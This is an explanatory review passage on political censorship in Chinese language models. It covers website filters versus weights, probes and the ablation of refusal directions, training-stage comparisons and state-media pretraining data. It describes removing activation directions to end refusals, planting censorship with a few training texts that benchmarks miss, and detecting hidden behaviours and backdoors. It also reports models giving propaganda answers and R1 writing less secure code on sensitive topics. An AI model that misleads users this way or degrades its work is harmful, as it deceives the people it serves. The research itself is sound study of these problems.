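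Doubao's results look even more contradictory. Its website blocked the fewest questions in March 2025, but Doubao refused 98.6 percent of requests about China in the 2026 experiment. The website test used mostly factual questions, while the later one used requests for help with political activity, and the company had probably changed the model in between. Doubao may also rely more on training than on filters, but the two studies can't establish that.

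A refusal received through an API may also come from the platform rather than the model. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the platform as refusals, including a "data inspection failed" error from Qwen, the same error that Ablove and colleagues had traced to the filter on Qwen's website. API tests can also miss other controls. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot's website sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history.

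Researchers can separate the filter's effects from the model's by testing a company's website and its published weights with the same questions. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu tried an early version of this with models hosted on Hugging Face. DeepSeek gave pro-government answers in both places, while Qwen and Baichuan tended to give more liberal answers on Hugging Face than on the companies' websites. But Qwen and Baichuan sometimes reversed their answers when Yu repeated a question in the same place, and the test used only seven statements and a few open questions, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

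## Political censorship traced in open model weights

The company's filters don't apply when someone runs downloaded weights. If the model still withholds political facts, the cause is in its weights, and therefore in its training. Researchers have found this behavior in models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. They have also altered networks to find where in them the behavior arises, and compared related models to find out which stage of training produced it.

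### R1 without DeepSeek's website

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected political prompts that R1 censors but American models do not treat as harmful. They took 96 sensitive categories from China Digital Times, which archives articles that have disappeared from the Chinese internet. They generated some of the prompts with GPT-4o and found the rest in Twitter and Reddit posts. They dropped any prompt that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept the roughly 10,030 remaining prompts that R1 censored.

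R1 openly refused only 2.7 percent of these prompts and answered the other 97.3 percent with canned text favorable to China. Its answer to a question about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, was that Taiwan had belonged to China "since ancient times" and that reunification would surely come. The reasoning section was empty in both kinds of response.

The team then wrote 30 new questions for each category, without selecting them by R1's response. R1 censored all 30 in 66 of the 96 categories. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions on the Great Leap Forward. The comparison between languages is less reliable because the team had kept only the original English prompts that R1 censored, which made the English rate 100 percent. R1 censored 99.6 percent of those prompts in Chinese translation and 61.2 percent in Farsi.

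Naseh and colleagues believed R1 was the first model with such censorship in its downloadable weights. Their own results count against this: DeepSeek-V3, released a month before R1, censored 13.4 percent of the same prompts. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B is older still, from September 2024. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested it in Chinese and found propaganda in 94 percent of its answers. The test came later, but published weights do not change. When screening their prompts, Naseh and colleagues had compared R1 only with American models.

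### From refusals to steered answers

Frank, the chief scientist of a company called MACE AI, had people classify the answers of four open models to Chinese questions about subjects such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang. An answer could fall into more than one category:

| Model | Accurate (%) | Propaganda (%) | Evasive (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 3 | 94 | 12 | 0 |
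| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 0 | 78 | 41 | 0 |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 88 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 34 | 9 | 59 | 0 |

Zhipu works under the same rules as Alibaba, so GLM-4-9B's accuracy shows that the rules do not make every released model behave the same way. Each model's 32 answers seem to come from only 16 questions, each asked once normally and once with an alteration to the network that had no effect.

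Frank also compared three generations of Qwen on 16 Chinese questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each answer that was not a refusal from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure propaganda):

| Model | Release | Refused (%) | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6.2 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Qwen3.5 gave the most heavily steered answers of the generations tested, but a test that counted only refusals would rank it as the most open. The same models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events, such as the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio, so they can discuss state violence neutrally when the state is not China.

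The trend over time is less certain than the steering itself. The fall from 25 percent to zero is a difference of only four answers, and the models differ in size. Gemini, the judge, is also unreliable on fine distinctions. In another of Frank's tests, it labeled 43 of 96 answers evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14. The rise from 4.33 to 5 could therefore partly reflect how Gemini scores answers.

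Frank's own work shows that small samples can mislead. In a wider screen of models reached through APIs, Moonshot's Kimi K2 appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 percentage points more often than Western ones when tested on eight pairs of questions. With 32 pairs, the gap was 9 points. The larger sample also eliminated a 75-point gap for one version of DeepSeek-V3 and reversed the result for Baidu's ERNIE, from 50 points more censorship of Western subjects to 74 points more censorship of Chinese ones. The comparison of Qwen generations used only 16 questions.

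The definition of a refusal matters as much as the number of questions. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) counted state-aligned answers as refusals. By that definition, the larger Qwen3-Next-80B refused 92 percent of 340 prompts on Chinese politics, but the figure doesn't show how often it openly declined to answer.

### A political direction inside the network

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every token into a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen3-8B the list has 4,096 entries, so researchers can treat it as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. If political prompts tend to lie on one side of that space and ordinary prompts on the other, the line from one group's average to the other's gives a political direction.

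A probe is a simple classifier, used here to separate political prompts from matched controls. Frank trained probes on 24 of each, and they classified all 48 prompts correctly at every layer tested, in every model. These perfect scores don't prove that the models contain a special detector for politics, because probes for food and technology also scored 100 percent, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels.

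A straight line on a sheet of paper can split three points into any two groups, unless the points lie in a row. A flat boundary in a space with 4,096 dimensions can almost always do the same for 48 points, whatever the labels mean, so perfect accuracy on the training examples proves nothing.

In a better test, Frank trained probes on five subjects, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested them on a sixth. At the best layer, the probes averaged between 94 and 100 percent accuracy, while probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing. The models therefore represent political sensitivity as a general idea. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini does too, at 99 percent, so a model can recognize a sensitive subject without censoring it.

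To find out whether a direction affects behavior, researchers remove it and see what changes. If $h$ is the activation and $\hat v$ is the political direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

If an activation had only two dimensions, with the political direction along the first, subtracting its political component would move it from $(3,2)$ to $(0,2)$ and leave the other information unchanged. In the tests on Qwen3-8B, Frank subtracted at least twice that amount, which reverses the political component instead of removing it and would move the point to $(-3,2)$ or further.

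Frank reports that the change ended refusals in all four models tested and produced accurate answers in three of them: GLM-4-9B, Phi-4-mini and the distilled DeepSeek model. The evidence for these three is thin because they had refused only two to five of 48 sampled prompts before the change. Across a panel of 32 answers, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from six to four.

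Qwen3-8B reacted differently, inventing events when it stopped refusing. It put Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen and Waterloo in place of the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticize the party in the 1950s. Frank writes that 72 percent of the answers had a wrong event or date, but the accompanying table gives 39 percent for wrong events and 20 percent for wrong dates. Removing a direction linked to ordinary safety refusals caused no wrong events, so the disruption from removing a direction does not fully explain the inventions. Frank concludes that in this model the political direction also encodes knowledge of the subject.

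Qwen3-8B does not seem to have a single direction that controls refusals on all political subjects. A direction computed from Tiananmen prompts ended refusals about Tiananmen, but one computed from eight subjects together lowered the refusal rate only from 23.6 percent to about 18 percent.

García-Ferrero and colleagues altered activations in the larger Qwen model. The share of political prompts counted as refused fell from 92 to 24 percent, while the model still refused 99 percent of harmful requests. In two smaller models, the same method also weakened refusals of harmful requests, so political and safety refusals may be easier to separate in a large model. The researchers did not check whether the new answers were true. Changing activations adds no facts, however, so any facts in those answers were already in the model's weights.

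They also found that the steering direction is spread over many of the network's dimensions, and they argue that refusal is more complex than earlier work suggested. This does not follow from the spread alone, because a single direction can have a component in every dimension.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for smaller parts of the mechanism among attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In three models, including Qwen3-8B, one head seems to start the shift towards refusal and later heads strengthen it. Each head has a small effect. Swapping the first head's activations between political and ordinary prompts changed Qwen3-8B's preference between continuations by about 1 percent, and disabling the corresponding head in Phi-4-mini left all 30 tested refusals in place.

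### Which training stage put it there

V3 censored 13.4 percent of the political prompts, while R1 censored all of them. The two share a base model, so the difference must come from post-training. The comparison favors V3, because Naseh and colleagues had chosen prompts that R1 censored. But in 86 of 96 categories, R1 also censored over 90 percent of new questions that had not been selected this way, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

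A comparison of two Llama models supports the same conclusion. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that searches for subjects a model refuses to discuss. On Tülu 3, whose safety data is public, it found over 80 percent of the 36 subjects the model was trained to refuse. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B discussed sensitive Chinese subjects such as Xinjiang and censorship, while DeepSeek's version, fine-tuned on R1's answers, refused to. The refusals therefore came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning. Rager and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish deliberate training from an unintended side effect.

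However, Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15 percent of the same distilled model's answers, and in at most 0.30 percent for the other five distilled models. The two teams used different prompts and defined refusal differently, which may explain some of the conflict. R1 and the distilled models were trained on the same SFT examples, but only R1 then went through a final round of reinforcement learning with a safety reward. That round is the likeliest source of R1's censorship if the distilled models hardly censor, but if they censor as much as Rager and colleagues found, the censorship was already in the SFT examples.

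Language is a further complication, because Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled models in English, whereas Frank found propaganda in 78 percent of the Chinese answers from the 7-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek made that version from a Qwen model, so the propaganda may come from Alibaba's training.

Frank's results for Zhipu also point to post-training. GLM-4-9B and the reasoning model GLM-Z1-9B share an architecture but differ in post-training. In Chinese, GLM-4-9B had a steering score of 1.08, compared with 3.75 for GLM-Z1-9B. GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 political questions in English but refused some questions on the same subjects in Chinese, even though it had the facts.

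Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared models' internal activations instead of their answers. They trained a related public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. For Qwen2.5-7B, prompts on sensitive Chinese politics stood out by 5.0 standard deviations. For an early 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the figure was 0.85, within the normal range. A comparison of Llama 2's base and chat models showed no such spike. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training but say they can't establish intent. Deliberately planted backdoors gave stronger signals, from 7 to 205 standard deviations.

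Perplexity, an American AI search company, tried to remove the censorship from R1 by training its own version, R1 1776, on 40,000 prompts about some 300 censored subjects. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 on all 10,030 of their prompts and found no refusals or scripted answers. But Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter version refused ten groups of subjects, most of them sensitive in China, when its weights were stored as 8-bit numbers to save memory. With 16-bit numbers, it refused none of them. Such slight rounding could hardly teach a model to censor, so the old behavior was probably still in the weights and Perplexity's training had only suppressed it.

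R1 1776 shows that further training can change a model's political answers, but it doesn't identify which stage first produced them, because post-training can override habits from pretraining as well as those from earlier post-training.

### How little training it takes, and what else changes

Naseh and colleagues also tested how easily censorship can be added. They trained a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with a few of R1's scripted texts about Taiwan. With 10 such texts, the model censored 82 percent of new questions on Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5 percent. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell. A developer could therefore add political censorship with a tiny part of its post-training data, and ordinary benchmarks would not reveal it.

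The effect spread beyond Taiwan. As the team added more set texts, the model increasingly censored other Chinese subjects and more often answered science questions without reasoning first. An empty reasoning section therefore does not prove censorship. In a balanced sample of 300 responses from the distilled Llama model, Rager and colleagues found empty reasoning sections in 96 percent of refusals, but also in some brief, harmless answers.

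Political training might also affect unrelated work. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that R1 wrote insecure code more often when a request mentioned a subject politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, even though the subject was irrelevant to the programming task. This correlation is not evidence of deliberate sabotage. The Taiwan experiment suggests one possible cause, which is that training on political prompts changes how the model handles similar requests.

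### State media and censored text in pretraining data

Some political bias enters before post-training begins. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public dataset of web text for training, and looked for passages that also appeared in articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found such passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer could not remove the material just by blocking those sites.

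To test the effect, the team continued Llama 2's pretraining on scripted news articles and then gave it ordinary English post-training. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's answers. Other Chinese state media and random Chinese web text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less. Pretraining data can therefore cause a political lean that survives at least one standard kind of post-training.

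Censorship also shapes training data by removing text. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) trained a classifier that distinguishes text that has passed through state censorship from text that has not, with 91 percent accuracy. They used it to evaluate popular models and found signs of censorship bias in all of them.

These influences reach Western models too. Waight and colleagues found that commercial American models could complete 3 to almost 10 percent of distinctive state-media phrases when given the opening words. Messing, who took part in the study, later reported substantially higher rates for newer models. In the same study, Claude Opus answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English 88 percent of the time, and GPT-4o did so 84 percent of the time, according to Osmonbekov (2026),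 in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*.

Pretraining data is a good explanation for this kind of political lean, especially in Chinese, but a poor one for R1's stock answers. R1 also gives these answers in English, without its usual reasoning, and models that share its base or its web sources give them far less often. Pretraining and post-training can also reinforce each other, since a model trained on many official articles needs few post-training examples to learn when to repeat them. Studies that treat American models as neutral will miss any bias that Chinese and American models both absorbed from the same web text.
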